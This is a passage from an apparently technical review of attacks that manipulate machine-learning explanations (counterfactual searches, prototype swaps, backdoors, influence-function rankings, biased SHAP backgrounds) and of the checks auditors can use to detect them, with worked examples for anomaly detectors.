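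Slack and colleagues used two datasets. Communities and Crime has 99 features of US communities, and the desired prediction is a low risk of violent crime. The protected group, meaning the group the audit is meant to protect from discrimination, is majority-Black communities. German Credit covers loan applicants, the protected group is women, and the search could change seven numerical features. The models were neural networks with four layers of 200 units.

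They attacked four search methods: Wachter's penalty method, a variant that favours changing few features, the prototype-guided method and DiCE. DiCE generated four counterfactuals for each case, and they kept the closest. The table gives average distances on test data, measured from the original case even when the search started from the perturbed one.

| Data | Search | Protected group | Other group | Other group with δ | Reduction | Model accuracy |
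|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | Wachter | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 | 20.1× | 80.9% |
| Crime | Sparse Wachter | 54.16 | 52.05 | 22.59 | 2.3× | 77.9% |
| Crime | Prototype-guided | 22.35 | 22.65 | 8.50 | 2.6× | 79.2% |
| Crime | DiCE | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 | 4.5× | 81.1% |
| Credit | Wachter | 5.65 | 5.08 | 3.16 | 1.8× | 72.0% |
| Credit | Sparse Wachter | 8.35 | 8.59 | 4.12 | 2.0× | 70.5% |
| Credit | Prototype-guided | 10.51 | 13.98 | 4.69 | 2.2× | 69.0% |
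| Credit | DiCE | 6.31 | 6.81 | 3.38 | 2.0× | 71.2% |

Ordinary models had an accuracy of 81.2% on the crime data and 71.1% on the credit data, so accuracy would hardly reveal the attack. The value of 13.98 is probably a misprint, because the paper reports a gap of only 0.06 between the groups there, and a reduction of 2.2 implies a distance of about 10.3.

The groups were nearly equal in most rows. The clearest exception is DiCE on the crime data, where the protected group's counterfactuals were 7 units further away. But the ordinary model's gap there was 24.4, so even in this case the manipulated model would have looked fairer.

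With Wachter's search on the crime data, the manipulated model also returned more distant counterfactuals than the ordinary model for people who don't get the perturbation. The ordinary model's average distances were 22.7 and 19.1, and adding δ made no useful difference. The manipulated model raised both averages to about 35. In an anomaly explanation, this increase would overstate the deviation.

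The attack was less effective on the credit data. Slack and colleagues suggest that more features make it easier to train a manipulated model. In a further test, using DiCE on census data from 33,000 people, the reduction was 2.1-fold, so the method is practical for larger datasets. The evidence covers only neural networks, and Slack and colleagues leave open whether decision trees or rule lists are vulnerable.

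### Why a plausibility check misses it

Slack and colleagues also checked whether the manipulated counterfactuals looked unrealistic. They measured the distance from each counterfactual to the nearest real case with the desired outcome, then divided it by the distance from that case to its own nearest neighbour with the same outcome. A ratio above 1 marks the counterfactual as an outlier. On the crime data, the manipulated models' counterfactuals were only slightly less realistic than those of ordinary models, and the ones found with δ were more realistic.

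This isn't surprising, because the attack concerns whether a closer counterfactual exists, and the ratio only measures whether a counterfactual lies near real data. On the small detector, the check would reject the closest counterfactual and accept a misleading one. The closest counterfactual for the account at (8, 1) is (5.70, 1.12), 2.31 units away. It lies 3.5 units from the nearest stored case, whose own nearest neighbour is 0.36 away, so its ratio is 9.7 and it fails. A counterfactual at (2.1, 1) is 5.9 units from the account, but its ratio is 0.35 and it passes.

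### Starting the search somewhere else

An auditor can start the search at a different point. Slack and colleagues tested three alternatives with Wachter's method on the crime data:

| Start of the search | Protected group | Other group | Other group with δ | Reduction | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case itself | 35.7 | 35.3 | 1.8 | 20.1× | 80.9% |
| Mean of cases predicted positive | 42.4 | 42.3 | 2.5 | 16.9× | 81.4% |
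| Random point | 16.2 | 15.7 | 3.8 | 4.3× | 80.2% |
| The case plus random noise | 11.7 | 10.3 | 8.6 | 1.2× | 75.3% |

Starting the search from the mean hardly helped, even though the starting point is then the same with and without δ. The objective still includes the distance from the case, so δ can still influence the search.

Noise almost eliminated the advantage. It has a standard deviation of 1 in each of the 99 features, so it moves the start by about 10 units, while the absolute entries of δ add up to less than 1. Adding noise to the search doesn't change the model's predictions, although Slack and colleagues describe the lower accuracy of 75.3% as a drawback of this defence. The accuracy and the size of δ differ between the rows, which suggests that they trained a new manipulated model for each start. If so, the loss of accuracy would affect only attackers, not honest model owners.

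On the credit data, a random start reduced the attacker's advantage more than noise did for all three methods on which the two were compared. Relying on a single noisy search is also unwise, because the explanation can change from one run to the next.

The original version of Wachter's method, in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), already guards against local minima by starting the search from several random points and keeping the best result. Slack and colleagues attacked a version with a single search from the case itself, which they describe as common practice. An additional start can't make the best result worse, so more starts should weaken the attack further, though they take more computing. Slack and colleagues didn't test this, and a model's owner could still try to make the close minimum hard to find from random starts.

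### Fewer features and smaller models

Limiting the search to fewer features also weakened the attack. Starting with the 99 features in the crime data, Slack and colleagues removed ten random features from the search at a time, trained a new manipulated model each time, and averaged over five runs. By the time 59 features remained, they could no longer produce counterfactuals that needed only small changes. The owner had fewer directions in which to mislead the search, but accuracy barely changed because the classifier still used all the features.

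This defence has a more serious drawback for anomalies. A feature left out of the search can't appear in the explanation, even if it caused the alarm. The feature selection in *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* has the same limitation.

Smaller models also gave the owner less freedom. Cutting the parameters to a quarter made the reduction in distance much smaller, but it also lowered accuracy from 80% to 72%. Slack and colleagues recommend the most compact model that is accurate enough for its purpose. An honest company can reasonably follow this advice, but if a dishonest company uses a larger model, an auditor can't easily tell whether it needed to.

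### Finding the closest counterfactual exactly

A search guaranteed to find the closest counterfactual defeats the attack. If A(x) is the closest point to x with the desired class, then A(x + δ), which also has that class, can't be closer to x. So the reduction can't exceed 1, however the owner trained the model. In the one-feature example, an exact search returns 9 with or without the shift.

Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, made it practical to search for the nearest counterfactual in networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. A 0-or-1 variable records whether each unit is active, and the rest of the network is linear, so an optimisation program can solve the problem exactly. To save time, the search starts at a very small distance, increases it exponentially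 until it finds a counterfactual, and then repeatedly halves the range of distances to locate the closest one.

An earlier exact method might never finish, even on a network with 20 neurons. Mohammadi and colleagues' method took about as long as gradient search on three datasets about income, criminal justice and credit. *CONFEX* (2025) uses a similar exact search as a baseline and notes that it also works for decision trees, whereas gradient methods can return suboptimal counterfactuals or none.

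The networks in Slack and colleagues' experiments used tanh units, which this approach could only approximate because they are curved. A dishonest owner could choose curved units for that reason. An auditor who wants a guarantee would have to require a type of model that the program can represent exactly.

### Diverse and robust searches

*Jiang and colleagues' survey* of robust counterfactuals treats stability under small input changes and stability under model changes as two of four separate problems. *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (2023) proposes to improve stability under small input changes by reporting several diverse counterfactuals instead of one. But diversity alone isn't enough against a dishonest model owner, because the attack in Slack and colleagues' experiments worked even when DiCE generated four diverse counterfactuals.

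*DiCE-Extended* (Bakir, Goktas and Akyuz, 2025) adds a robustness term to DiCE that compares each counterfactual with a slightly noisy copy of itself. The term doesn't address the attack, which depends on a new search from a slightly different case. It also seems to have little effect, since changing its weight from 0 to 1 altered the measured robustness by only about 0.0003.

### The same attack on an anomaly detector

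Suppose a pump manufacturer also sells the detector that monitors its own and a competitor's pumps, and wants faults in its own pumps to look minor. It could train the detector with a fixed offset δ and build the same offset into its pumps' sensors. A customer who tests the detector on recorded faults that lack the offset would see similar counterfactual distances for both brands.

Much of the method should carry over to the autoencoder explanation, because it minimises an objective with the same two parts. To adapt Slack and colleagues' formula, the attacker can replace (f(x′) − 1)² with (s(x′) − t′)², where s is the anomaly score and t′ is slightly below the threshold. Using only the excess over the threshold would cause a problem, because the formula requires a smooth objective and the slope of the excess changes abruptly where the search stops.

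Slack and colleagues train the model to give the perturbed case itself the desired class. A detector trained this way would not flag the perturbed case, so this goal has to change if the attacker wants to alter only the explanation. The score s(x + δ) must then stay above the threshold while a normal point lies close by. Slack and colleagues don't report how often adding δ changed the verdict in their experiments, so it's unclear how much the attack depends on that change.

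Training the detector could be easier than training a classifier because most detectors learn only from normal data. These data do little to constrain the score far from them, so the owner can reshape it there without making the detector look less accurate. But training could also be harder, because the owner needs example anomalies too, and these may vary too much for a single δ to work on all of them. Searches in December 2026 found no test of the attack on an anomaly detector and no independent replication of the original results.

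The small detector isn't vulnerable. Its gradient leads straight towards the nearest stored case, which stays the nearest along the whole path, so the search always reaches the closest counterfactual. The owner could mislead the search only by changing the pool or replacing the distance score with something more flexible.

### Using a real stored case

Showing the nearest stored normal case avoids the attack even when a neural network produces the verdict. The program calculates the distance to every case in the pool and picks the closest, so it can't get stuck in a local minimum. Adding δ to the flagged case can change which stored case is shown, but it changes the distance to the nearest one by at most the length of δ, so it can't make a distant case appear close.

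The model's owner still has some influence over the counterfactual if the model decides which stored cases count as normal, as in NICE. If the stored cases themselves are false, the defence fails altogether, because an exact comparison still returns a planted case such as (7.5, −3) if it is the nearest. An auditor therefore has to check where the stored cases came from as well as how the program chooses among them.

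### Training models to give better counterfactuals

Owners can use the same control over the model to improve explanations. In *Learning Models for Actionable Recourse*, Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) used adversarial training so that people who received an unfavourable decision would, with high probability, have a way to change it.

*Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) aims to train networks whose counterfactuals resemble real cases and don't require people to change fixed features such as age. During training, a gradient search generates counterfactuals for a sample of cases. The network learns to give real members of the target class a higher score for that class than it gives the counterfactuals, so unrealistic changes gradually stop flipping its prediction. Points from early in each search, where no feature has changed much, serve as adversarial examples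 that the network must still classify correctly.

They compared this with ordinary training on nine datasets. Implausibility, measured as the average distance between a counterfactual and real cases of the target class, fell by 15.6% on average. When some features had to stay fixed, the distance to a counterfactual fell by 18.5%. The results varied a lot, as the four real tabular datasets show. The last two columns give the share of searches that found a valid counterfactual without changing age.

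| Data | Reduction in implausibility | Reduction in distance with age fixed | Valid, ordinary training | Valid, counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.2% | 4.0% | 99% | 70% |
| California housing | 10.7% | 44.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit card default | 10.1% | −18.2% | 100% | 74% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10.7% | 66.0% | 100% | 97% |

On the credit card data, counterfactuals became more distant and harder to find. Altmeyer and colleagues argue that lower validity isn't a defect, because longer searches can raise it and the lost counterfactuals may have been of little use. But the distances cover only valid counterfactuals, so if the searches failed on the hardest cases, the averages for the census and credit card data look too good.

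A counterfactual that is not allowed to change age cannot show an auditor whether the model relies on it. On the credit card data, counterfactual training reduced the model's measured sensitivity to age from 0.20 to zero, so an explanation that omits age is accurate. On Give Me Some Credit, measured sensitivity rose from 0.16 to 0.71, so the explanation would hide a feature that the model had come to use more, although Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that the measurement may be unsuitable for that dataset.

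They also warn that an owner could misuse the method by steering explanations towards features that some groups find harder to change. This would be hard to detect with an exact search, because the counterfactuals would be the closest ones for that model.

Counterfactual training might also help remove a planted δ. It made networks much more resistant to small adversarial changes, usually with little loss of ordinary accuracy, and it still helped when Altmeyer and colleagues used it only for the second half of training. A customer with access to the weights could therefore fine-tune a purchased model this way and compare its counterfactual distances before and after. Nobody appears to have tried this on a manipulated model. The method requires labelled classes, so a detector trained only on normal data would need example anomalies to start the searches from.

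## Replaced prototypes and manipulated training-example attributions

Some explanations show training examples that supposedly led to the model's decision. Prototype networks take these examples from a small fixed set, while influence functions rank all training cases by their estimated effect on a prediction. Hoffmann et al. and Ghorbani et al. changed such explanations by altering the input. A model owner or data supplier can change the explanations without altering the input.

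### How a prototype gets its picture

A prototype begins as a list of numbers in the network's internal representation, with no picture attached. Training adjusts these numbers, and a step called projection then replaces each prototype's numbers with those of the training-image patch whose representation is most similar. The prototype then stays fixed, and users see the patch as its picture. Finally, training adjusts the last layer, which gives each prototype a weight for each class. To classify a new image, the network multiplies the image's similarity to each prototype by the weight, adds up the results for each class, and picks the class with the highest total.

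Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, showed that the projected patches don't have to come from the training images. They trained ProtoViT, a recent prototype network, to recognise 200 bird species. They then replaced each prototype with the most similar patch from a collection of car photographs and fine-tuned the last layer. Fine-tuning can compensate for much of the change. For example, if a replacement lowers all of a prototype's similarities by a tenth, raising its weights by a ninth restores its contributions exactly.

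They also tried photographs of 13 bird species missing from the training data, and a simpler attack that only swapped the images during the projection step. The table shows the average accuracy over five runs.

| Network inside ProtoViT | Original prototypes | Other birds, simple swap | Other birds, matched patches | Cars, simple swap | Cars, matched patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 77.6% | 79.7% | 68.6% | 77.8% |
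| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 83.7% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 82.7% | 85.6% | 74.5% | 85.7% |

With matched car patches, the two larger networks lost only 1.5 and 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. The best one reached 85.7%, close to the 85.8% that ProtoViT's developers had published for the unmanipulated version, so a buyer who checked only accuracy would not notice the manipulation. In one explanation, the most important evidence for the species was the similarity between the bird's eye and a car headlight, which scored 3.23 out of 4.

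A whole car would look obviously out of place in an explanation of a bird, but Baniecki and Biecek note that users may not notice the swap when they see only small patches. Patches from other birds would be even harder to recognise as wrong.

Running each displayed patch through the network and comparing the result with the stored prototype does not expose the manipulation, because the prototypes really are representations of car patches. Comparing the prototypes with the original training images works better. Without manipulation, projection makes every prototype match some training patch exactly, whereas a car patch would match none. But this comparison requires access to the training data, and the owner can defeat it by adding the misleading images to those data.

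Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks aren't inherently interpretable. Their experiment shows that a network's high accuracy is not evidence that its prototypes are meaningful. It is weaker evidence against the interpretability of networks that haven't been manipulated, since their prototypes at least come from the right kind of image.

### Explanations that hide a trigger

PIP-Net, another prototype network, has no projection step, so this swap doesn't work on it. Baniecki and Biecek attacked it with a backdoor instead. They fine-tuned the network so that a small pattern in a corner of the image, the trigger, would reverse its prediction. They did this for networks that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant and for others that classified bone X-rays as normal or abnormal.

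In the first version of the attack, an extra training goal kept the explanation of an image with the trigger close to the original network's explanation of the same image without it. This disguised the attack, and the trigger reversed 75% to 91% of predictions, depending on the network and dataset. The second version dropped that goal, so the network could show prototypes that seemed to support the false prediction, and the trigger reversed 78% to 97% of predictions. Accuracy on images without the trigger fell by 0 to 6.4 percentage points. Inspecting all the prototypes doesn't expose the backdoor, because the images that illustrate them don't contain the trigger.

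A backdoor mainly attacks the verdict. If it causes an abnormal X-ray to be classified as normal, there is no alarm to explain. It matters more for explanations when it causes a normal X-ray to be classified as abnormal, since a false alarm with convincing prototypes could waste a lot of an analyst's time.

Baniecki and Biecek suggest concept bottleneck models as a defence. These models first predict named concepts such as "blue wing" and then choose a class from these alone. People label the concepts in the training data, so there is no projection step to manipulate. This is sensible for birds, but an anomaly explanation would list concepts rather than show a normal case, and someone would have to name in advance the ways cases can be abnormal. Baniecki and Biecek also knew of no research on backdoors against these models. They also suggest ProtoPDebug, which lets people correct a network's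 prototypes. People using it could notice prototypes that show car headlights, but probably not a well-chosen patch from another bird.

### Influence functions

The influence of a training case z on an explained case t is

I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The product H⁻¹∇L(z) estimates how extra weight on z would move the parameters, and ∇L(t) translates that movement into a change in the loss on t. With this sign convention, a negative score means that z helped the model to predict t. Some papers reverse the sign.

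Suppose a model predicts the same number θ for every case, with the loss (θ − x)²/2. Trained on the values 1, 2, 3 and 10, it predicts their mean, 4. H is 1, so the influence is −(4 − t)(4 − z). For a new case at 12, the four training cases score 24, 16, 8 and −48. The explanation would therefore show 10 as the training case that helped most.

### Changing the ranking through the model

Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, changed only the model, not the data or the attribution formula. Their attacker searches for model parameters that raise the score of a chosen training case and lower the average score of all the cases ranked above it. The search stays close to the original parameters so that the model's accuracy hardly changes.

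They tested this on logistic regression models that classified images from features computed by a pretrained network. For each dataset, they picked 50 training images and ran a separate attack to move each one to first place.

| Data | Honest accuracy | Success with at most 3 points of accuracy lost | Best success | Accuracy lost at best success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.8% | 64% | 90% | 5.7 points |
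| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 92.2% | 88% | 94% | 5.4 points |
| Caltech-101 | 94.9% | 74% | 85% | 3.8 points |

Giving the chosen image more weight in training never moved it to first place, so the attack depends on targeting the influence scores. But the attack can't always succeed. Yadav and colleagues prove that, for any k, there are datasets in which no logistic regression model puts a certain training case among the top k.

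The experiment ranked images by their total influence on a test set, a measure that a data market might use to pay suppliers. Explaining an alarm instead requires ranking training examples by their influence on that one case. This ranking may be easier to change for a single alarm, but the owner would have to mislead analysts about many alarms with the same model. No one has tested whether that is possible.

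A second attack, which needs no search, multiplies all the weights of a two-class logistic regression by a positive constant. This leaves every predicted label the same but changes the influence scores. Each training case's score contains the factor σ(−m), where σ is the logistic function and m is the case's margin, which is positive if the model classifies the case correctly. If two cases have margins of −1 and 1, the factor is 2.7 times as large for the misclassified case. Tripling the weights changes the margins to −3 and 3 and the ratio to 20. Larger weights therefore tend to move misclassified training cases up the ranking.

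Yadav and colleagues used this scaling to sabotage a method that makes a later model fairer by reweighting training data according to influence. The attack changed the gap between groups in favourable decisions by up to 16%, while accuracy stayed similar.

They suggest that the owner could give a cryptographic proof of honest training, or that an auditor could check that the parameters minimise the training loss, as the influence formula assumes. Simply scaled weights would fail that check. But the owner usually also chooses the penalty that training puts on large weights, and a weaker penalty produces larger weights that do minimise the loss. An auditor should therefore also ask for the training settings.

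An owner could also invent the scores, but Yadav and colleagues show that this is easier to detect. Genuine scores for many test cases have a simple mathematical structure, so an auditor who can submit test cases can find invented scores without seeing the training data.

### Changing the ranking through the data

A supplier can make its own examples appear more often in explanations without control over the model. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) covers a supplier whose pay depends on how many of its examples are among the 100 most influential for each validation case. The supplier slightly alters real examples before handing them over, without changing their labels. The results are relevant here because an explanation would draw its examples from the top of the same list.

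In the Shadow Attack, the supplier trains its own models on similar data and changes each image in the direction that would increase its influence on those models. The Outlier Attack only requires query access to the existing model. It changes each example until the model becomes less confident of the correct label. Such examples tend to have large gradients, so the formula gives them large influence scores.

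The Shadow Attack raised the supplier's share of the top 100 places to 206–456% of its original value, and the Outlier Attack raised it to 185–644%. The paper's abstract gives these as increases "by" at least 200% and by 185–643%, but the tables report the new share divided by the old one, so 200% means the share doubled.

In the strongest test, a supplier of about 1% of the training images increased its share of the top 100 places from 0.98% to 6.31%, with gains in 98% of the validation cases. Random noise of the same size had no effect. The supplier still held only about six of every 100 places, and Wang and colleagues don't report how many of its images reached the top few, which are the ones an analyst would see.

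The supplier has to prepare its examples before the model is retrained on them, and retraining could in principle undo their effect. Wang and colleagues prove, under smoothness assumptions, that changing one of n training cases shifts the other cases' influence scores by an amount of order 1/n. So if the supplier provides only a small part of the data, an example that is influential on the old model will usually stay influential on the new one.

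Less subtle changes can also raise a related measure, the memorisation score. This is the probability that the model labels a training case correctly when the case is in the training data, minus the probability when it is not. Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025), in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, replaced images with their matrix pseudoinverses. When they altered ten images, one network's average score for those images rose by 0.43 to 0.62, depending on the dataset. The supplier needed no knowledge of the other training data, but the altered images look unnatural, so anyone who looked at them would probably notice.

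### Credit in distributed training

In federated learning, several organisations, called clients, train one model without sharing their data. Each client trains a copy on its own data and sends the parameter changes to a server, which may credit each client with the accuracy it adds. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) showed that one client can inflate this credit. The client generates synthetic images of classes missing from its own data and adjusts them so that its parameter changes point in the same direction as the shared model's recent changes.

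The attacker started last of ten clients in the credit ranking and finished between second and seventh across nine combinations of dataset and network. Changes in the shared model's accuracy ranged from −4.4 to +7.1 points. A standard filter for unusual parameter changes caught the attacker in at most 2% of rounds, whereas picking a client at random would have caught it in 10%. In one test, the new attack moved the last-placed client to fourth, while the Shadow and Outlier attacks, adapted to this setting, moved it only to sixth and eighth.

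It's debatable how much of the extra credit is false, because the client's image generator already contains information about the missing classes. Where the shared model improved, the client may have earned part of its higher rank. The experiment measured credit for whole clients, using Shapley values and a leave-one-out test, so it doesn't show that a false example would appear in an explanation. The result would matter for explanations if an operator used such credit to decide whose data to trust as a source of references.

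### When the explained case is an outlier

In the example with the values 1, 2, 3 and 10, the training case at 10 has the largest absolute score for every explained case except one at exactly 4, where all the scores are zero. Influence functions favour such high-loss outliers even if nobody has planted them. *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* tested the effect of suppressing them, using a set of text messages with added rules, such as labelling all French messages as spam. It measured the share of examples shown for a French message that were also French. Ordinary influence functions scored 76% to 82%, while RelatIF, which penalises training cases that affect many predictions, scored only 20% to 30%. Many of the messages that revealed the rule had a high loss, so RelatIF removed them.

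On images, RelatIF's examples were more similar to the explained case, so suppressing outliers helps with ordinary cases. The paper argues that outliers should stay in the explanation when the explained case is itself ambiguous. This applies even more strongly to anomalies. For a case at 12, the training case at 10 is the best comparison, and suppressing it would leave only 1, 2 and 3. However, a supplier may have planted the 10, and the influence score can't be used to detect this.

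Attributions are also less stable for unusual cases. Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, calculate an interval for how far such scores could move if the training data changed slightly. Its width grows with the square root of the explained case's self-influence, a measure of how unusual its internal representation is. A flagged case with 100 times the usual self-influence gets an interval ten times as wide.

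On CIFAR-10, the method guaranteed the order of 68.7% of pairs, whereas an analysis based on ordinary distance guaranteed none. The guarantee covers changes in the data but not a deliberately manipulated model. It is also least reliable for anomalies, because the program limits an explained case's self-influence to twice the highest value in the training data. If a case's true self-influence exceeds that limit, the interval is narrower than the theorem allows.

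Self-influence can also help find bad training data. When Li and colleagues gave 10% of the training images wrong labels, the fifth of images with the highest self-influence included 94.1% of the mislabelled ones. Those errors were random. Against deliberate poisoning, the accuracy of the influence estimate matters too. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) shows that ordinary influence functions often underestimate the effect of removing data, and describes poisoning attacks that they miss but the rescaled version detects. The formula also underestimates the effect in the small example. It predicts that removing the 10 will raise the loss on the case at 12 by 12, but the loss actually rises by 18.

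### What would carry over to an anomaly detector

None of these attacks has been tested on an anomaly detector. The X-ray networks come closest, but they were trained on labelled abnormal images. They also handled unfamiliar inputs badly. PIP-Net is supposed to abstain when an image matches none of its prototypes, but Baniecki and Biecek found that their medical networks treated about 65% of bird photographs as familiar and never abstained.

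Replacing prototypes should be harder in a detector such as PatchCore, which has no last layer to fine-tune after a swap. *Exploring Intrinsic Normal Prototypes within a Single Image for Universal Anomaly Detection* (2025) counts PatchCore's stored patches as prototypes. If every replacement is within a distance ε of the patch it replaces, no distance score changes by more than ε, so only verdicts within ε of the threshold can change. The owner would need patches that are close in the network's representation but misleading to a person. The car headlight suggests that such patches exist, but the bird classifier relied on fine-tuning to recover its accuracy.

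*Toward Scalable and Unified Example-based Explanation and Outlier Detection* (Chong, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) combines explanation and outlier detection in one network. The network classifies an image by its similarity to real training images and uses the sum of the similarities to detect outliers. If an attacker swaps the prototypes, fine-tuning the last layer could restore the classifications, but not an outlier score that doesn't use that layer's weights. A customer could therefore check for a swap by looking for a rise in false alarms.

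A detector is easier to manipulate if it compares a case with one thing and displays another. *ProtoX-AD* (2026), a detector for time series, learns prototypes as lists of numbers and uses a separate network to turn them into readable signals. If that network plays no part in the scoring, the detector's owner can change how every prototype looks without changing any verdict. *Interpretable Graph-Level Anomaly Detection via Contrast with Normal Prototypes* (2026) avoids this problem by using real normal graphs as prototypes. Real prototypes still depend on trustworthy training data. *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (2024) notes that ProtoAD, another time-series detector, needs training data free of anomalies, which is hard to guarantee in practice.

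Influence functions add little to the small detector. Only the nearest stored case, (2.2, 1.3), influences the score of the account at (8, 1). Removing it raises the score from 5.81 to 6.00, while removing either of the other stored cases has no effect. An attacker would therefore have to change the pool or the flagged case.

Scaling the weights could be a more serious problem for Sipple's network, which classifies readings as real or artificial. If its output comes from a logistic function, the owner can triple the input to that function and adjust the alarm threshold to match, without changing which readings raise an alarm. But with a tolerance of 0.01, the reference pool consists of readings that score at least 0.99, and readings that used to score 0.82 would now qualify. Anomalies in the training data could then enter the pool and appear as normal references. Filling the pool with a fixed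 share of the highest-scoring readings would prevent this, because scaling doesn't change the order of the scores.

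## Selective choice among valid explanations, and how to check it

An explanation provider can mislead an analyst without changing the flagged case, the stored data or the detector. Most alarms have several valid explanations, and the provider can compute them all and show the most convenient one.

Take the small detector with the scheduled job at (8, −6) added to its pool, so that all four stored cases are genuine. The account at (8, 1) scores 5.81 whatever the display shows, but the reference depends on the rule for choosing it:

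| Rule | Reference | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest straight-line distance | (2.2, 1.3) | (5.8, −0.3) |
| Shortest distance by NICE's formula | (8, −6) | (0, 7) |
| Fewest differing features | (2, 1) or (8, −6) | (6, 0) or (0, 7) |

With feature ranges taken from the enlarged pool, NICE's formula puts (8, −6) at a distance of 0.959 and (2, 1) at 0.968. The choice between the first two rules didn't affect the diagnosis with the original three cases, but now it determines whether the analyst looks into traffic or login time. The third rule produces a tie, so the outcome depends on a tie-break that may be undocumented. A provider who wants the alarm to look like odd working hours can show (8, −6) and cite a published method to justify it.

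### A definition of cherry-picking

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, define this kind of selection for classifiers. Their definition starts from a set F of models, a set M of explanation methods, and a utility function u(x, e) that measures how good explanation e is for case x. The admissible explanations of x are all those that some method in M produces for some model in F:

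E(x) = {A(f, x) : f in F, A in M}.

The utility function ranks the explanations in E(x), with a fixed rule for ties. An explanation is cherry-picked if the provider shows it even though another ranks higher. If a method involves chance, each random seed counts as a separate method, so trying many seeds enlarges E(x).

In the example above, the admissible explanations are the four stored cases. Showing (8, −6) is cherry-picking if the utility is straight-line closeness, where it ranks last, but correct if the utility is closeness by NICE's formula, where it ranks first. Whether a choice counts as cherry-picking therefore depends on the utility the provider actually used, and an auditor only learns the one the provider states.

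Hinns and colleagues call the resulting loophole omittance. The provider looks at the explanations, picks one, and then reports a reasonable utility that ranks it first. In their example, a 30-year-old woman in temporary work who earns €25,000 is refused a loan. The counterfactual with the fewest changes raises her income to €28,000 and changes her gender to male. The provider wants to hide that gender matters, so it reports a scaled straight-line distance as its utility. By that measure, the best counterfactual has an income of €26,000, a permanent job and an age of 31. Its distance is 1.025, compared with 1.044 for the one that changes gender. Both utilities are standard, and neither looks suspicious by itself.

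### What an auditor can find out

How much an auditor can check depends on access. An auditor with full access has the code, model, seeds and stated utility, and can repeat the whole procedure. Hinns and colleagues tested this on the Adult census data, where a random forest predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They generated explanations with a version of DiCE that copies randomly chosen features from other records, first one at a time and then more, until the prediction changes. Ten seeds gave ten candidate explanations for each person. The provider secretly avoided any explanation that changed sex, relationship or marital status.

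When the provider claimed to show the closest counterfactual, the auditor could catch the lie by recomputing the distances, because some of the explanations shown weren't the closest. When the provider instead claimed to show the counterfactual with the fewest changes, checking the first ten people's explanations revealed nothing. Ties were common, so an explanation that avoided the three features often needed no more changes than any other. Among the first 100 people, eight had an explanation with more changes than necessary.

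An audit with full access can therefore work if it samples enough cases. If 8% of cases expose the provider, a random sample of ten misses all of them 43% of the time, while a sample of 36 finds at least one 95% of the time. But the audit requires the provider to disclose all the seeds it tried.

An auditor with partial access often lacks the seeds. Hinns and colleagues ran the search with 50 seeds for the model and 50 for the explanations, each time with and without the ban on the three features, and averaged the results over 500 people. In 25 of the 100 pairs, the run with the ban changed fewer features on average than the run without it. The search stops at the first change that works, so a ban can keep it from making unnecessary changes. Changing the version of DiCE affected the results even more than changing the seed. An auditor who compares average quality therefore can't distinguish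 selection from ordinary variation.

This result is convincing for quality measures, but an auditor who suspects a particular omission can test for it better by counting how often the explanations mention the suspected features. If honest runs changed one of the three features for even 5% of people, it would be practically impossible for 500 explanations to never mention them by chance. But the auditor has to guess what the provider is hiding, and the test loses its power if the provider hides it in only a few important cases.

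At the lowest level of access, a checker sees only the explanations, for example when loan applicants compare the letters they received. Hinns and colleagues show that selection is undetectable at this level if any model and any explanation method are allowed, because every explanation is then admissible. Some information about the model helps. Suppose a bank says it uses a linear model, but its explanations imply that an income above €50,000 helps women and harms men. No linear model behaves that way, so the bank's description must be false.

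An auditor can show that the provider didn't give the best explanation by finding one better one, but confirming that the provider did give the best requires ruling out every alternative. That is usually infeasible for generated counterfactuals. If the explanation is the nearest stored case, it takes one pass through the pool of stored cases, provided the auditor has the pool and the rule for selecting from it.

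### Biased background samples

Feature attributions allow the same kind of selection. SHAP calculates a feature's influence by replacing its value with values from a set of background cases, so the attribution depends on which cases are used. In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) chose background cases that hid a sensitive feature's influence, without changing the model.

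In the earlier example with the score s(u, v) = uv, an equal mix of the references (0, 4) and (4, 0) gave u and v 8 points each. If the provider instead fills SHAP's background with nine cases at (0, 4) for every one at (4, 0), u gets 14.4 and v only 1.6. All of these background cases are real and score 0.

In Laberge and colleagues' scenario, an auditor wants to know whether a company's model produces different outcomes for two groups because of a sensitive feature such as race or gender. The company gives the auditor the model's outputs for everybody. For privacy reasons, it then supplies the full records of only a few hundred people, from which the auditor calculates the SHAP values. The company samples one group honestly and biases the sample of the other, which serves as the background.

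Drawing many honest samples and keeping the best one hardly works, because their averages are all similar. The company therefore gives each potential background case j a weight ωⱼ and draws its sample according to these weights. If Φⱼ is the sensitive feature's attribution with j as the only background case, it minimises

Σ ωⱼ Φⱼ + λ · W,

with the sign of the first term reversed if the honest attribution is negative. W measures how far the weighting shifts the distribution of the model's outputs, and λ sets how much the company cares about staying inconspicuous. The company tries several values of λ and keeps the most effective one that its own copy of the auditor's tests would catch less than 10% of the time.

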